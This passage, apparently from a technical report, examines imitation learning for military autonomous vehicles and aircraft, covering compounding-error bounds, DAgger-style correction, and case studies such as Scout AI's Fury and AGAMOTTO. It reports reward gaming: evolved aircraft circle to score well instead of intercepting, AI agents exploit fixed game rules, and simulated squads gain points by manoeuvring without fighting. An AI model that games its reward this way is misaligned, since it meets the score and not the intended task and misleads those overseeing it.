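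The simplest tactic was to fly towards an enemy aircraft, turn round as soon as it came within missile range, and flee. At first the score measured only the distance between the evolved and demonstrated flight paths, and every evolved aircraft flew straight past the enemy. None had switched its radar to tracking mode, so none could detect that the enemy was in range. The researchers added a heavy penalty for every moment the radar setting differed from the demonstration. After about 600 hours of simulated flying, the method found the right pattern.

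A second tactic repeated the turn three times, to tempt the enemy into wasting missiles, and ended with an interception. Evolving this behaviour took about 2,200 simulated hours (92 days), and the evolved aircraft turned back towards the enemy sooner than in the demonstration. Gorton and colleagues counted the result as a success.

In the last experiment the enemy flew a patrol instead of a straight line, and the evolved aircraft began to fly in circles. The demonstrated flight looped close to its starting point, so an aircraft circling there was never far from the demonstrated path. Circling therefore scored better than flying at the enemy and then failing to turn, even though flying at the enemy was the first half of the tactic. The researchers changed the scoring formula so that early minutes counted more than later ones. This produced the feints, but even after some 3,000 simulated hours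 the best aircraft kept flying ellipses and never made the final interception.

These tests of tactics were closed-loop, which makes them more demanding than the Dutch and Brazilian comparisons, but they were also very narrow. The evolved aircraft flew against one opponent in two dimensions, from the same starting position as in the demonstration. Gorton and colleagues could not vary that position because the score compared the two paths moment by moment. They tried comparing events instead, which would have allowed different starting conditions, but did not get good results. To keep the search from taking far too long, they also limited it to eight of the simulator's more than 400 building blocks and fixed settings such as the turn angle in advance.

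SoarTech, an American company, also used programs as its experts. In *A Comparison of Behavior Cloning Methods in Developing Interactive Opposing-Force Agents*, its researchers describe the desired tactics with a state machine or behaviour tree, two common kinds of hand-written script. They run the script, record what it does and train a neural network to imitate the recordings. The network then improves through closed-loop practice in a game environment. Because cloning starts the network close to the intended tactics, it does not have to discover them by trial and error. The abstract reports better task performance and more stable training, but gives no figures.

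SoarTech copies an existing program because a network, unlike a script, can go on learning. Copying a program also let the FFI researchers check their results, because they knew the rule behind every demonstration and could inspect an evolved flow chart to see whether it contained the same rule. Nobody can do that with a human expert. But success with such a program does not show that the method could copy a pilot's tactics. A program of 15 steps follows its rule every time, and its steps fully explain what it does, whereas pilots are less consistent and know more.

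Companies can train AI pilots for real aircraft without imitating human pilots. The German company Helsing prepared its Centaur system for test flights in Saab's Gripen E fighter by having it compete against itself in a simulator, according to Defense News' *Saab, Helsing let Gripen fighter fly with AI in charge* (2025). Helsing calculated that this gave Centaur the equivalent of 50 years of a human pilot's experience, more flying than any air force could record from one expert. This kind of practice is attractive if the aim is to win, but the case for imitation is stronger where the machine has to behave like a particular kind of person.

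### Which levels have been tested

The evidence is strongest for aircraft control. Dantas and the KTH thesis copied pilots' handling of an aircraft, and the cloned policies of Guevarra and colleagues and of Freitas and colleagues flew simulated aircraft in closed loop. For tactics, none of these studies combined human experts with a closed-loop test. TNO used human experts but tested only in open loop, while FFI and SoarTech ran their policies in simulated worlds but used no human experts. A more convincing trial would record pilots choosing their tactics and then test the policy against an opponent those pilots had never met.

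None of these studies tested judgement. The Brazilian pilot did not have to decide whether the target was legitimate, and the training data for TNO's models included no examples of a crew holding its fire. DARPA's experiments on battlefield triage come closer to testing judgement, because they involve choices on which experienced medics disagree.

### Scout AI's Fury

Scout AI's Fury is the clearest current attempt to train a military model on its operators. The company uses the name for both a model that drives vehicles and one that plans missions, but the evidence that operators' behaviour shaped the system concerns the driving model. Scout AI states on an undated web page that models of this type are "trained on human imitation and simulation data", so recorded driving is only part of the training, and the company does not give the proportions.

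According to Nominal, Scout's software supplier, an operator talks into a microphone while test-driving Scout's all-terrain vehicles. Software transcribes the speech and attaches it to the video and vehicle readings from that moment. Some remarks are descriptions, such as "Steep terrain ahead", and others are instructions, such as "Reverse into a K-turn". If an instruction is attached to the right few seconds of video and steering, the model can learn what the vehicle should do in response. Engineers later correct the start and end times and add detail. In one of Nominal's examples, they turn a remark about detecting an obstacle into an entry about a pedestrian who crossed unexpectedly.

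The operators' later notes on what they were thinking serve a more ambitious purpose, as they might help a model move from control towards tactics. A steering log may show that a driver slowed before a dip in the track, but only the driver can explain that she suspected a ditch on the far side. With enough notes like this, a model might learn to slow down for possible ditches in places where no driver had slowed before.

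It may not work so neatly, because skilled operators often cannot explain what they do. A driver who writes an explanation after the drive also knows how it ended, and may give a tidier reason than the one she acted on. Hindsight can affect the corrected labels too, because an engineer who marks the frame in which a pedestrian appears may choose a moment before the driver had noticed anyone. Remarks spoken during the drive are less affected by hindsight, but a driver on rough ground has little time to talk.

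Scout could test the value of the notes by training one model with them and another without, then counting how often a safety driver has to take over from each on an unfamiliar trail. Neither Nominal nor Scout's announcements report such a comparison, any success rates, the number of operators or the hours of driving recorded. There is therefore little public evidence for the driving model beyond claims by Scout and its supplier. In its funding announcement, Scout AI reported $11 million in Pentagon contracts during its first year, which shows that the military is interested but not how well Fury drives.

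The company also promises retraining in the field, which might help a vehicle adapt to new terrain. But each round would change the policy, so earlier test results might no longer apply.

The better-known strike demonstration mostly concerns the planner, which Scout AI (2026) calls the Fury Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator and presented in February in a video filmed in central California. A commander states an objective, and the planner draws up a mission and submits it for approval. It then sends instructions to a ground vehicle and several drones, and changes them as reports come in. According to the company, the planner reads each vehicle's documentation and writes commands in a format that the vehicle's existing software accepts without changes.

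Such a planner could direct vehicles whose driving software contained no imitation. It also seems to have learned little from recorded operators. Jacobs reports that the planning model had more than 100 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and delegated work to models of about 10 billion parameters on the vehicle and the drones. Scout's chief executive said the company takes the kind of large model that powers chatbots and retrains it for military planning and perception. Neither account mentions training the planner on commanders' decisions or specifies whether the ground vehicle in the demonstration had learned its driving from people.

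Scout stresses the commander's approval and an operator who supervises throughout, while Jacobs writes that the final sequence ran without human intervention in real time. Both accounts can be true if the commander approved the plan at the start and then watched. In that case, the commander made the decision to attack, and the system had to find the truck and get a drone to it.

One staged strike also provides little evidence about reliability. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official quoted by Jacobs, thinks the United States has to pursue such systems to stay competitive, but he points out that their reliability is hard to verify when civilian versions sometimes fail at online shopping. Scout estimated that the system needed at least another year of development before it was ready to deploy.

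## How small copying errors grow over a mission

A policy can agree with its expert on 99.9 per cent of recorded decisions and still fail on many of its trips, because each error changes what it observes next. Mislabelling one photograph doesn't make the next one harder for a network to sort, but a driving policy that steers badly has to make its next decision from a worse position.

Suppose the supply vehicle's policy turns the wheel slightly too far on a straight stretch, leaving the vehicle pointing one degree to the right of the track. At 20 miles per hour, it drifts about 16 centimetres sideways each second. After three seconds it is nearly half a metre off line. No recording shows the view from there, so the policy is more likely to make another error, which takes the vehicle further out, where the view is even less familiar. Self-induced shift can build up in this way even when the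 weather, terrain and enemy stay the same.

*An Invitation to Imitation*, a draft chapter of the textbook *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, describes a policy that learned to steer a car in a video game from recordings of a person driving. A simple linear formula could predict the steering well enough, so the task was not too hard to learn. The policy's error on held-back recordings was close to its training error, so it had not just memorised its training data. It still failed three or four times per lap. No amount of extra data brought it near the performance of a policy that received corrections from the driver, because more laps by a good driver mostly add more views from the middle of the road.

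A policy can also repeat an error because it receives its own previous actions as input. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a car approaching a yellow light. A driver who is braking is nearly always still braking a moment later, so the policy learns to repeat its previous action. If it brakes once by mistake, the car keeps braking.

### The εT² bound

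Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the worst-case cost of these errors grows with the square of the number of decisions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the exact form:

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + εT²

T is the number of decisions in the mission. J(π*) is the expected total cost when the expert drives, and J(π̂) is the same quantity when the policy drives. Each decision has a cost between 0 and 1, such as 0 if right and 1 if wrong. The error rate, ε, is the average chance that the policy's action differs from the expert's in the situations the expert encounters. An open-loop test on fresh recordings estimates ε.

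The derivation is short if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. The policy and the expert start from the same place, and until the policy makes its first error, it faces the situations the expert would have faced, so ε describes its chance of error. The chance of at least one error during the mission is at most the sum of the chances at each decision, which is εT. Without an error, the mission has the same cost as the expert's. With one, the extra cost is at most T, because at worst the policy incurs the maximum cost of 1 at every decision and the expert would have incurred none. The expected extra cost is therefore at most εT × T, or εT².

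The derivation makes no assumption about what happens after the first error. Because ε measures the policy's errors only in situations the expert encountered, the bound has to allow for complete failure everywhere else.

### One minute of driving

Suppose the policy makes ten decisions a second for one minute (T = 600), and each decision has a one-in-a-thousand chance of error (ε = 0.001), regardless of earlier decisions. If the vehicle recovers from each error before the next decision, the expected number of wrong decisions is 600 × 0.001 = 0.6.

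Now suppose the vehicle never recovers, so that the first error and every later decision count as wrong. Decision number t is then right only if the policy has made no error in decisions 1 to t, which has a probability of 0.999ᵗ. The chance that decision t is wrong is therefore 1 − 0.999ᵗ, and the expected number of wrong decisions is the sum of these chances from t = 1 to t = 600:

Σ (1 − 0.999ᵗ) = 600 − 0.999 × (1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰) / 0.001 ≈ 600 − 451 = 149

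The same error rate now produces about 250 times as many wrong decisions. The policy makes no errors on 55 per cent of trips, but on the other 45 per cent it makes an average of about 330 wrong decisions per trip.

The table gives the expected number of wrong decisions for three mission lengths, with the same error rate.

| Decisions | Time | Always recovers at once | Never recovers | εT² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
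| 60 | 6 seconds | 0.06 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 600 | 1 minute | 0.6 | 149 | 360 |
| 6,000 | 10 minutes | 6 | 5,003 | 36,000 |

Without recovery, lengthening a mission from six seconds to a minute multiplies the number of wrong decisions by 83, close to the hundredfold increase we would see if errors grew with the square of mission length. By ten minutes, almost every mission has gone wrong. The total number of wrong decisions can't exceed 6,000, so a bound of 36,000 is no longer informative.

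Recovering by chance hardly reduces the number of errors. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which, in effect, a wrong output persists until another error happens to reverse it. Kääriäinen's formula gives about 126 wrong decisions for the one-minute trip.

The average of 149 is less than half the bound of 360, mainly because errors are spread across the minute and many come when little of the trip is left. Errors that all come at the start do more damage. *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning* (Janson, 2024) gives a three-state example, which can be adapted to the supply vehicle. Suppose the policy copies the driver perfectly except at a fork by the depot gate, where it takes the wrong road on 60 per cent of trips and never gets back. In an open-loop test it makes an average of 0.6 errors in 600 decisions, so its error rate is still 0.001. In use, however, it gets all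 600 decisions wrong on 60 per cent of trips, and its average of 360 errors per trip equals the bound.

### Coverage and recovery

Most real vehicles fall between instant recovery and no recovery. Ross and colleagues measure recovery by u, the most that one wrong action can add to the mission's total penalty if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On open grass, a driver might need five decisions to get back on line, so u would be about 5. Beside a ravine, u could be as large as the number of decisions left in the mission.

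If ε is the error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches, the extra cost is at most uTε, which grows only in proportion to mission length. However, recordings of the expert do not provide that error rate. Even when u is small, meaning the expert could recover from the mistake, the policy may not have learned how.

Spencer and colleagues deal with this by adding a measure of coverage. They define C as the largest ratio between how often the policy visits any situation and how often the expert did. If the policy has its wheels on the verge 1 per cent of the time and the driver had hers there 0.1 per cent of the time, the ratio for that situation is 10. With ε again taken from the expert's recordings, the extra cost of a cloned policy is at most the smaller of two numbers:

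min(TCuε, T²ε)

For the one-minute trip with u at 5 and C at 10, the bound is 600 × 10 × 5 × 0.001 = 30, compared with 360 before. If the driver never touched the verge, C is infinite and the bound returns to 360. Cleaning the recordings strictly can also raise C, because it may discard the few recoveries they contain.

Coverage matters less if one of the candidate policies is the expert's own. Spencer and colleagues call this the easy regime, because enough data can reduce the error rate to zero and leave nothing to compound. In their "Goldilocks" regime, no candidate matches the expert exactly, but the expert has at least occasionally visited every situation the policy will reach. A simulator can then help correct for the shift without asking the expert again. In the hard regime, no candidate matches the expert and the recordings lack some situations the policy reaches. Spencer and colleagues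 regard quadratic growth in this regime as unavoidable without asking the expert again.

They also found that the standard imitation-learning benchmarks they examined were all easy, and that plain behaviour cloning did very well on them. High benchmark scores are therefore poor evidence that a policy will stay on course in the field. A supply run probably belongs in a harder regime, because the driver may use information that the policy lacks and will try to avoid ditches, so the demonstrations may not show how to recover from one.

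### Longer missions and the number of recordings

Ross and Bagnell treated the error rate as given in their bound. Foster and colleagues examined how the policy's performance depends on the number of recorded missions, n, and reached a more optimistic conclusion. Researchers usually estimate the average error per decision and then allow for the damage after the first error. Foster and colleagues instead estimated the chance that the policy's choice differs from the expert's at least once during the mission, which is 45 per cent in the one-minute example and 60 per cent in the example with the fork.

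For a policy trained with log loss, they proved that this chance is at most roughly proportional to 1/n and need not rise with the length of the mission. Suppose missions become ten times as long and every decision can add to the cost. Under the older analysis, engineers might need 100 times as many recorded missions to keep the extra cost the same. Under the newer one, ten times as many are enough, and if the cost depends only on whether the whole mission succeeds, engineers need no more recordings than before. This is plausible because longer recordings contain more decisions to learn from.

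This result is consistent with the εT² bound because the worked example held the error rate at 0.001 for every mission length, whereas Foster and colleagues allow it to fall when the policy trains on longer missions.

Their result depends on three conditions. First, the candidate policies must include the expert's, so the result applies to what Spencer and colleagues call the easy regime. Second, the learned policy must use the same weights throughout the mission, as nearly all practical systems do, because different weights for each step would have to be learned separately. Third, the expert must be consistent. When experts vary, like the drivers who passed the burnt-out lorry on different sides, a mission ten times as long can again require 100 times as many recordings.

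Foster and colleagues also ran experiments in which policies copied experts trained by reinforcement learning. On a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copies did no worse relative to the expert as the task got longer. The researchers accept that cloned policies are often unstable in practice and that interactive correction by an expert often helps. They think the assumptions in current theory are too coarse to explain why.

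### Exponential growth with continuous actions

Foster and colleagues' guarantee requires the policy to match the expert's actions exactly with high probability. A policy can do this when choosing whether to brake or which road to take, but steering angles are continuous. If the driver steers 4 degrees and the policy steers 4.01, the difference counts as an error under a strict count, so the policy makes an error at practically every decision. The error rate is then close to 1, which makes the εT² bound useless.

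*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that, for a simple class of functions, a learner with n examples can reduce the typical size of its error to about 1/n, but its expected rate of exact matches remains zero. For steering, it is therefore more useful to ask how fast an error grows than how often the learner matches the operator exactly.

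A small copying error can grow exponentially over a mission. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of control problems in which a policy can copy the recordings closely, but on at least one of the problems its error in use grows by a factor of about 1.05 per decision, up to a ceiling. This factor comes from their construction, not from measurements of a particular vehicle. At that rate, a one-centimetre error would exceed 1.3 metres after 100 decisions, or ten seconds of driving at ten decisions per second.

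The result is surprising because the systems constructed in the paper are stable, meaning that each one settles after a disturbance, both with no control and under its own expert's control. The policy's corrections make the errors grow. Suppose two trucks respond differently to the wheel, so that a correction that steadies one makes the other sway more. Each truck's driver keeps it steady, so the recordings contain too little swaying to show which kind of truck it is. A policy that learns the wrong correction amplifies every small sway.

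Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system of this kind. Applying no control caused larger errors at first, but in the long run it did better than every learned policy they tried. It is still not a solution, because it does not copy what the expert does.

The exponential result applies to smooth policies that react only to the current observation and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every situation. It holds for these policies whatever the training method, so inverse reinforcement learning would not help without further practice in the environment. The problem is worse for an unstable vehicle, such as a hovering helicopter, which drifts away unless somebody keeps correcting it. For such vehicles, no method that learns only from recordings of the expert can rule out exponential growth.

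The walking robot used by Foster and colleagues also had continuous actions, yet its errors did not grow with the length of the task. This is compatible with the result of Simchowitz and colleagues, who prove that errors grow exponentially in some systems but not how common those systems are. Foster and colleagues' theory fits choices between a few options, such as which fork to take, while Simchowitz and colleagues' result concerns continuous control, such as steering. A military vehicle needs both. The other conditions of Foster and colleagues' theory are least plausible for tactical choices, because experienced soldiers often disagree and use information that the policy lacks. Neither theory therefore guarantees in general that a cloned policy will stay on course.

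### What limits the growth

Action chunking can prevent errors from growing exponentially if the vehicle settles by itself after a disturbance, according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. While the vehicle carries out a chunk of actions, the policy does not react to its own errors, so it cannot amplify them. If the chunk is long enough, the disturbance dies away before the policy receives its next observation.

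Many robots get this stability from a conventional low-level controller. The policy specifies a position, and the controller makes rapid adjustments to reach it. The errors of a cloned policy should therefore be less likely to grow exponentially if it gives headings and speeds to a drone's autopilot than if it sets the speed of each motor.

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) attributes most of the benefit of chunking to the use of earlier observations, rather than to the policy making fewer decisions (60 instead of 600 on a one-minute trip, with ten actions per chunk). The last action in a chunk relies on a view from about a second before, when the vehicle had drifted less and the scene looked more like the recordings. This works if the motion is smooth and the policy can predict from the older view what the expert would do a second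 later. Those assumptions are reasonable for holding a course along a track, but not when something unexpected appears.

If the vehicle is unstable, the recordings have to change. One method adds small random disturbances to the expert's actions during recording. When the wheel twitches, the driver corrects it, so the demonstration includes both a small deviation and how to recover from it. Pomerleau did something similar in software by shifting ALVINN's camera images sideways. The analysis in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection* indicates that random noise produces examples in the directions where errors would otherwise grow. On a simulated running robot, strong enough noise improved the policy about as much as more elaborate methods that return to the expert repeatedly.

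Simchowitz and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for vehicles that the expert's corrections keep stable. If the expert's data are spread widely enough around the usual path, errors compound only to a limited extent under plain behaviour cloning.

Few commanders would want a computer to deliberately disturb the steering of an ammunition truck on a mountain road, so engineers might have to collect these recordings in a simulator or on safe ground. Small disturbances also teach the policy only about small deviations, so steering noise would not show it how to get back after ten minutes on the wrong road.

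### Which missions are most exposed

The number of decisions in a mission can exaggerate or understate the danger. A chapter of the textbook Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning suggests treating T as an effective length, which depends on how long one mistake can go on causing others. For example, Crusher, an off-road robot from a DARPA project, typically travelled 0.5 to 10 kilometres between human-provided waypoints. If a vehicle reaches each waypoint safely, an earlier steering error has little chance to affect the next leg. In the aerobatic display by Freitas and colleagues, the simulator's autopilot flew the stretches between manoeuvres, so the cloned policy started each manoeuvre from a fairly normal position. A policy that has to fly for an hour without such help has much longer to drift.

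Recovery from an error depends on the machine and its surroundings. A ground vehicle that detects it is off course can often stop and wait, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying. Near the front, stopping may be dangerous too. A wrong turn that wastes two minutes on a training range could expose a supply vehicle to enemy fire before it can get back on course. Armed forces are also likely to want these policies most where jamming cuts off the operator who could otherwise steer the vehicle back.

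The εT² bound can understate the risk of irreversible acts. It assumes that the loss from any one decision is at most 1, but killing a farmer by mistake is not comparable to a late turn. For such acts, the relevant measure is the chance of making even one error. Suppose an armed system makes 20 decisions per mission about whether to fire, and wrongly fires in one decision per thousand. The chance of at least one wrongful shot is about 2 per cent in a single mission and 86 per cent over 100 missions. These figures assume that errors do not compound, and perfect recovery after an error would not lower them.

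As small copying errors compound, a drone may drift from its planned approach until its camera shows the target from an angle absent from its training data, which would probably raise the chance of misidentifying the target. Requiring a person to approve each shot takes the final decision away from the policy, but the operator may still have to rely on the view from a badly positioned drone.

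## Correcting the copy with expert feedback and rewards

A cloned policy drifts off course because its training data contain few of the situations that its own errors lead to. The obvious remedy is to let the policy make those errors and ask the expert what to do next. Ross and colleagues turned this idea into a method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. For the supply vehicle it would work like this:

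1. The driver records some trips, and engineers train a policy on them.
2. The policy drives, and the vehicle records every view it reaches.
3. The driver labels those views with the steering she would have used.
4. Engineers add the labelled views to all the earlier data, train a new policy on the whole collection and go back to step 2.

After the last round, they test all the policies and keep the best.

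If the first policy drifts half a metre towards a ditch, the driver labels the view from that position with a turn back to the track. The second policy then has an example of how to recover. It will make other errors, which give the driver new views to label. Engineers keep the old data so that the new policy can still handle ordinary driving.

The first few policies may be so poor that they mostly reach situations a better policy would never encounter, so in DAgger the expert can drive part of the time. At each decision, the vehicle carries out either the expert's action or the policy's, chosen at random, and the probability of using the expert's action falls from round to round.

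Ross and colleagues tried DAgger in a kart-racing game where extra laps by a human expert had not improved a cloned policy. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. After five rounds the policy almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did. They also tried it in Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. The program always jumped well before an obstacle, so it gave no examples of how to get free of one, and a policy cloned from it often got stuck. DAgger's early policies got stuck too, but the expert labelled those situations and the later policies learned to escape.

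The method also works with a person and a real aircraft. *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (2012) describes a drone that learned to dodge trees while flying at a fixed speed and altitude. The policy controlled only its sideways movement. As the drone followed the policy's commands, a pilot moved a joystick to show what it should have done.

### Why the cost grows in proportion to mission length

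Under plain cloning, the worst-case extra cost grows with the square of the number of decisions, T. With DAgger it can grow in proportion to T:

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uTεₙ + a constant

As before, J is the expected total cost of a mission, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to that cost if the expert takes over right after it. The new term, εₙ, is the average error of the best single policy on all the situations that the successive policies reached in N rounds of training.

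The proof replaces the expert with the policy one decision at a time. Suppose the policy makes the first 101 decisions of a mission instead of the first 100, and the expert makes the rest. The only new risk is that decision 101 is wrong, which would add at most u to the cost. Replacing the expert for the whole mission takes T of these steps, so the extra cost is at most u times T times the error rate.

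For the one-minute trip of 600 decisions, with an error rate of 0.001 and u at 5, this comes to 3 (leaving out the constant), compared with 360 under the cloning bound. But the improvement depends on the expert being able to recover. DAgger can teach a policy how the driver gets back from the verge, but no label can show how to get back from the bottom of a ravine. Beside a ravine, u could therefore be 600, and the bound would be 360 again. Ross and colleagues accept that in the worst case their approach has no advantage over cloning.

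The error rate also has to be low, so one policy must match the expert in both ordinary and odd situations. If the driver turned back because of a radio warning that the policy does not receive, more labels will not solve the problem. In theory, the number of training rounds required grows roughly in proportion to uT, which would mean thousands for the one-minute trip, but the kart game needed only 15.

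### Taking over the wheel

DAgger requires people to steer a vehicle that does not respond to them. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that drivers rely on feedback. A driver who turns the wheel and feels no response tends to turn it further, so her labels show more steering than she would use if she were actually driving. Sharing control by coin toss can feel like a delay in the steering and may cause the same overcorrection. Giving the expert more control reduces the problem but makes the method more like plain cloning.

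Their alternative, human-gated DAgger, lets the expert decide when to take control. The policy drives until she thinks the vehicle is in danger. She then takes over completely, brings the vehicle back to safety and returns control to the policy. Only the actions she takes while driving go into the training data.

Kelly and colleagues compared behavior cloning, DAgger and the human-gated version of DAgger on a real car weaving between simulated parked cars, with a safety driver on board. All the policies started from the same 10,000 recorded actions. DAgger and the human-gated version then went through five rounds of corrections, with up to 2,000 new labels in each, and the cloned policy received the same amount of extra data. In the final test, the cloned policy left the road six times and had one collision. DAgger's policy left the road once and had one collision, while the human-gated policy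 stayed on the road and had no collisions. The researchers acknowledge that these numbers are very small. In their simulated tests, DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the policy was in control more of the time. They suspect that the human labels were getting worse.

The researchers also used the expert's takeovers to measure risk. They trained several networks instead of one, recorded how much the networks disagreed whenever the expert took over, and used this to set a threshold for dangerous disagreement. In simulation, a policy that started in situations above the threshold had 12 times as many collisions per metre as one that started below it, and left the road 20 times as often. In principle, the car could use the level of disagreement to decide when to switch to a more cautious controller.

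One weakness is that a takeover usually comes after the mistake. If the policy turns towards a ditch and the driver grabs the wheel two seconds later, the data show how to get away from the ditch but not how to avoid the turn that led there. The driver's inaction is also hard to interpret, because she may approve of the driving or may not have noticed the problem.

### Disturbing the expert on purpose

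Adding small disturbances while the expert drives is another way to record recoveries, and it keeps an unfinished policy away from the controls. It is hard to decide how large the disturbances should be. Turning the wheel by a tenth of a degree adds almost nothing new to the recordings, while turning it by 20 degrees makes the driver spend the trip correcting errors that the policy would never produce.

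DART, which Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) developed at Berkeley, matches the disturbances to the policy's own errors. Engineers record a few demonstrations, train a policy and measure how its actions differ from the expert's. They then add noise of a similar size and kind while the expert records more demonstrations. If the policy often steers two degrees wrong but gets the speed right, they disturb the steering by about two degrees and leave the throttle alone.

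Four people used DART to teach a Toyota robot to push clutter aside and grasp an object. On average, the resulting policies did 62 per cent better than those from plain cloning. DART also reduced performance much less than DAgger during data collection, which matters for a machine that can break or hurt someone. On a simulated walking humanoid, DART's noise lowered the expert's score by 5 per cent during training, while the policies that DAgger ran scored 80 per cent less than the expert.

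Laskey and colleagues' theory assumes that noise does not change how the expert behaves, but they admit that this may be false for people. A truck driver who expects the wheel to twitch may well slow down and keep away from the edge, and the policy would then learn from unusually cautious driving.

### Corrections under military conditions

All of these methods suit a small, unarmed vehicle on a training range, where the track is safe, a driver can stand by, and a mistake does only minor damage. They are much harder to use for decisions about fighting.

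An expert who labels a combat situation afterwards does not face the consequences of the choice. The pilot with the joystick at least watches his drone approach the tree. An officer who marks recordings "hold fire" or "fire" is not under attack, has time to think and will never find out what the other choice would have led to. Kelly and colleagues studied delays in steering, not tactical decisions, but the missing feedback probably distorts tactical labels too. The labels could be better or worse than decisions made in combat, since a calm officer may judge better than a frightened one, but they would still describe decisions made under different conditions.

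DAgger also needs the policy to reach the bad situations that its own mistakes lead to, and nobody can let an armed drone attack the wrong people to collect a correction. Engineers would have to use a simulator. The guarantee then covers only the situations that the simulator produces, in which programmers have set the friction of the mud and the path the farmer walks. If a real farmer does something else, the drone is again imitating in a situation its training data doesn't cover.

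An expert can take over only with a working radio link and enough time to react. Kelly and colleagues state that their method is unsuitable where the expert cannot quickly spot and react to danger. Jamming cuts the link, and once a missile is launched, there is very little left to take over. An expert could still label the logs of vehicles that return, but vehicles that drive into a ditch under fire tend not to, so the logs would come mostly from the trips that needed the fewest corrections.

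Recording with deliberate disturbances avoids some of this, because the expert stays in charge throughout. It helps with small control errors, but it is much less clear what a small disturbance to a decision to open fire would be.

### Starting from imitation, continuing with reward

Expert correction can bring a policy close to its teacher, but it can't show the policy when a different action from the teacher's would have worked better. Reinforcement learning can, because it scores the results of actions rather than their similarity to the teacher's. But a policy that starts with random actions may never succeed. Imitation can supply a reasonable first policy, as it did for SoarTech's simulated opponents, and trial and error then improves it.

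The US Army Research Laboratory sponsored an early version of this idea. *Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction* (2018) proposed that a machine should learn as a student does, from a teacher who demonstrates a task, steps in while the student practises and later offers criticism. It aimed for a system that soldiers could train in the field without an expert programmer. Scout AI's use of staff criticism to train Fury resembles the criticism stage.

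The first working part covered demonstrations and interventions. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes how a person watched the policy act and took control when necessary, and the system retrained on what the person did. This concentrates the data on the moments when the policy needs correction, whereas DAgger requires a label for every state the policy visits. The researchers expected the combination to produce a better policy than demonstrations alone, with less training data.

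A later part, *Integrating Behavior Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Improved Performance* (2019), added reward by training the policy on two objectives at once. One was to match the human, and the other was based on Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward from each action. Keeping the first objective matters early on, because the reward estimates are still poor and a policy that followed them alone could quickly lose what it had learned from the demonstrations.

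Larger projects have used the same order. AlphaStar, the program that reached the top competitive level in the strategy game StarCraft II, learned from hundreds of thousands of recorded expert games and also practised against itself (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021, *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*). No army has that many recorded battles, and Goecks and colleagues used no demonstrations in their own work at the Army Research Laboratory. In simulation, their trained "artificial commander" performed significantly better than the human and doctrine-based baselines. They also cite a warning that games, unlike real command, have fixed rules, which AI agents regularly exploit.

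Civilian robot makers now train real machines with a combination of demonstrations, human corrections and rewards. In late 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence trained a vision-language-action model on demonstrations, on corrections by people who took over when the robot went wrong, and on the robot's own successes and failures. The company reported that this more than doubled the rate at which the robot completed some of its hardest tasks, such as making espresso, and roughly halved the failures. Unlike an espresso-making robot, an armed vehicle can fail repeatedly without serious consequences only in a simulator.

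### A dogfight against predictable opponents

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Dogfight*, combined the two methods for air combat. In their simulator, an uncrewed aircraft had to chase an opponent, keep it within 15 degrees of its nose for five seconds and hit it with its only missile. The policy learned by minimising

(1 − λ)L_RL + αλL_BC

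L_RL falls as the policy's expected reward rises. L_BC is the squared difference between the policy's action and the expert's. The number α brings the two onto a similar scale, and λ sets how much imitation counts. In one version λ started at 0.5 and fell by 0.0002 each round, so imitation would stop after 2,500 rounds. In the other, the program estimated the reward for the expert's action and for the policy's, and imitated the expert only where the estimate for the expert's action was higher.

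The table gives the percentage of fights that ended in a missile hit, with the second version of λ in the last column. "Reinforcement learning alone" is SAC, the strongest tested method that used no demonstrations.

| Opponent's flight path | Expert | Cloning alone | Reinforcement learning alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Weaving | 100 | 73 | 98.5 | 100 |
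| Circling | 100 | 65 | 76 | 96.5 |

The combination clearly helped. TD3, the reinforcement learning method that inspired its design, scored 0, 25 and 0 per cent by itself. But the expert, a set of rules built into the simulator rather than a pilot, hit the target every time. The new policy, which had copied the expert from 20 recorded fights, at best matched that hit rate. It earned more reward than the expert against the straight and weaving opponents, but less against the circling one. None of the opponents reacted to being chased, so the test could not show what the policy would do against a pilot trying to survive.

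### AGAMOTTO and the leader's plan

Corbett (2026) describes a prototype planning aid for small army units in *AGAMOTTO*, an Army Cyber Institute paper named after the tool. AGAMOTTO would take a leader's mission from the Army's existing map software, run it in a simulator and suggest a better course of action. It has to do this within six hours, on a computer that a unit could own.

In the first tests, a simulated squad of about ten soldiers had to destroy an enemy squad in a mock village at the National Training Center in California. Corbett tried five versions of reinforcement learning without demonstrations, and each finished in under four hours. In four, the squad killed nobody. The fifth averaged one enemy kill and half a friendly loss per run, which did not count as success either.

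Corbett thinks the policies settled too early on a mediocre solution. The reward may have encouraged this. A squad earned 0.002 points for each decision that took it closer to the enemy and lost only 0.0008 for each that took it further away, so even walking back and forth produced a small net gain. Over 5,000 steps, assuming one decision per step, approaching constantly would earn 10 points, while killing all ten enemy soldiers earned 9.5. The standard version averaged 7.75 points without a single kill, so a squad could apparently score quite well by manoeuvring near the enemy and never fighting.

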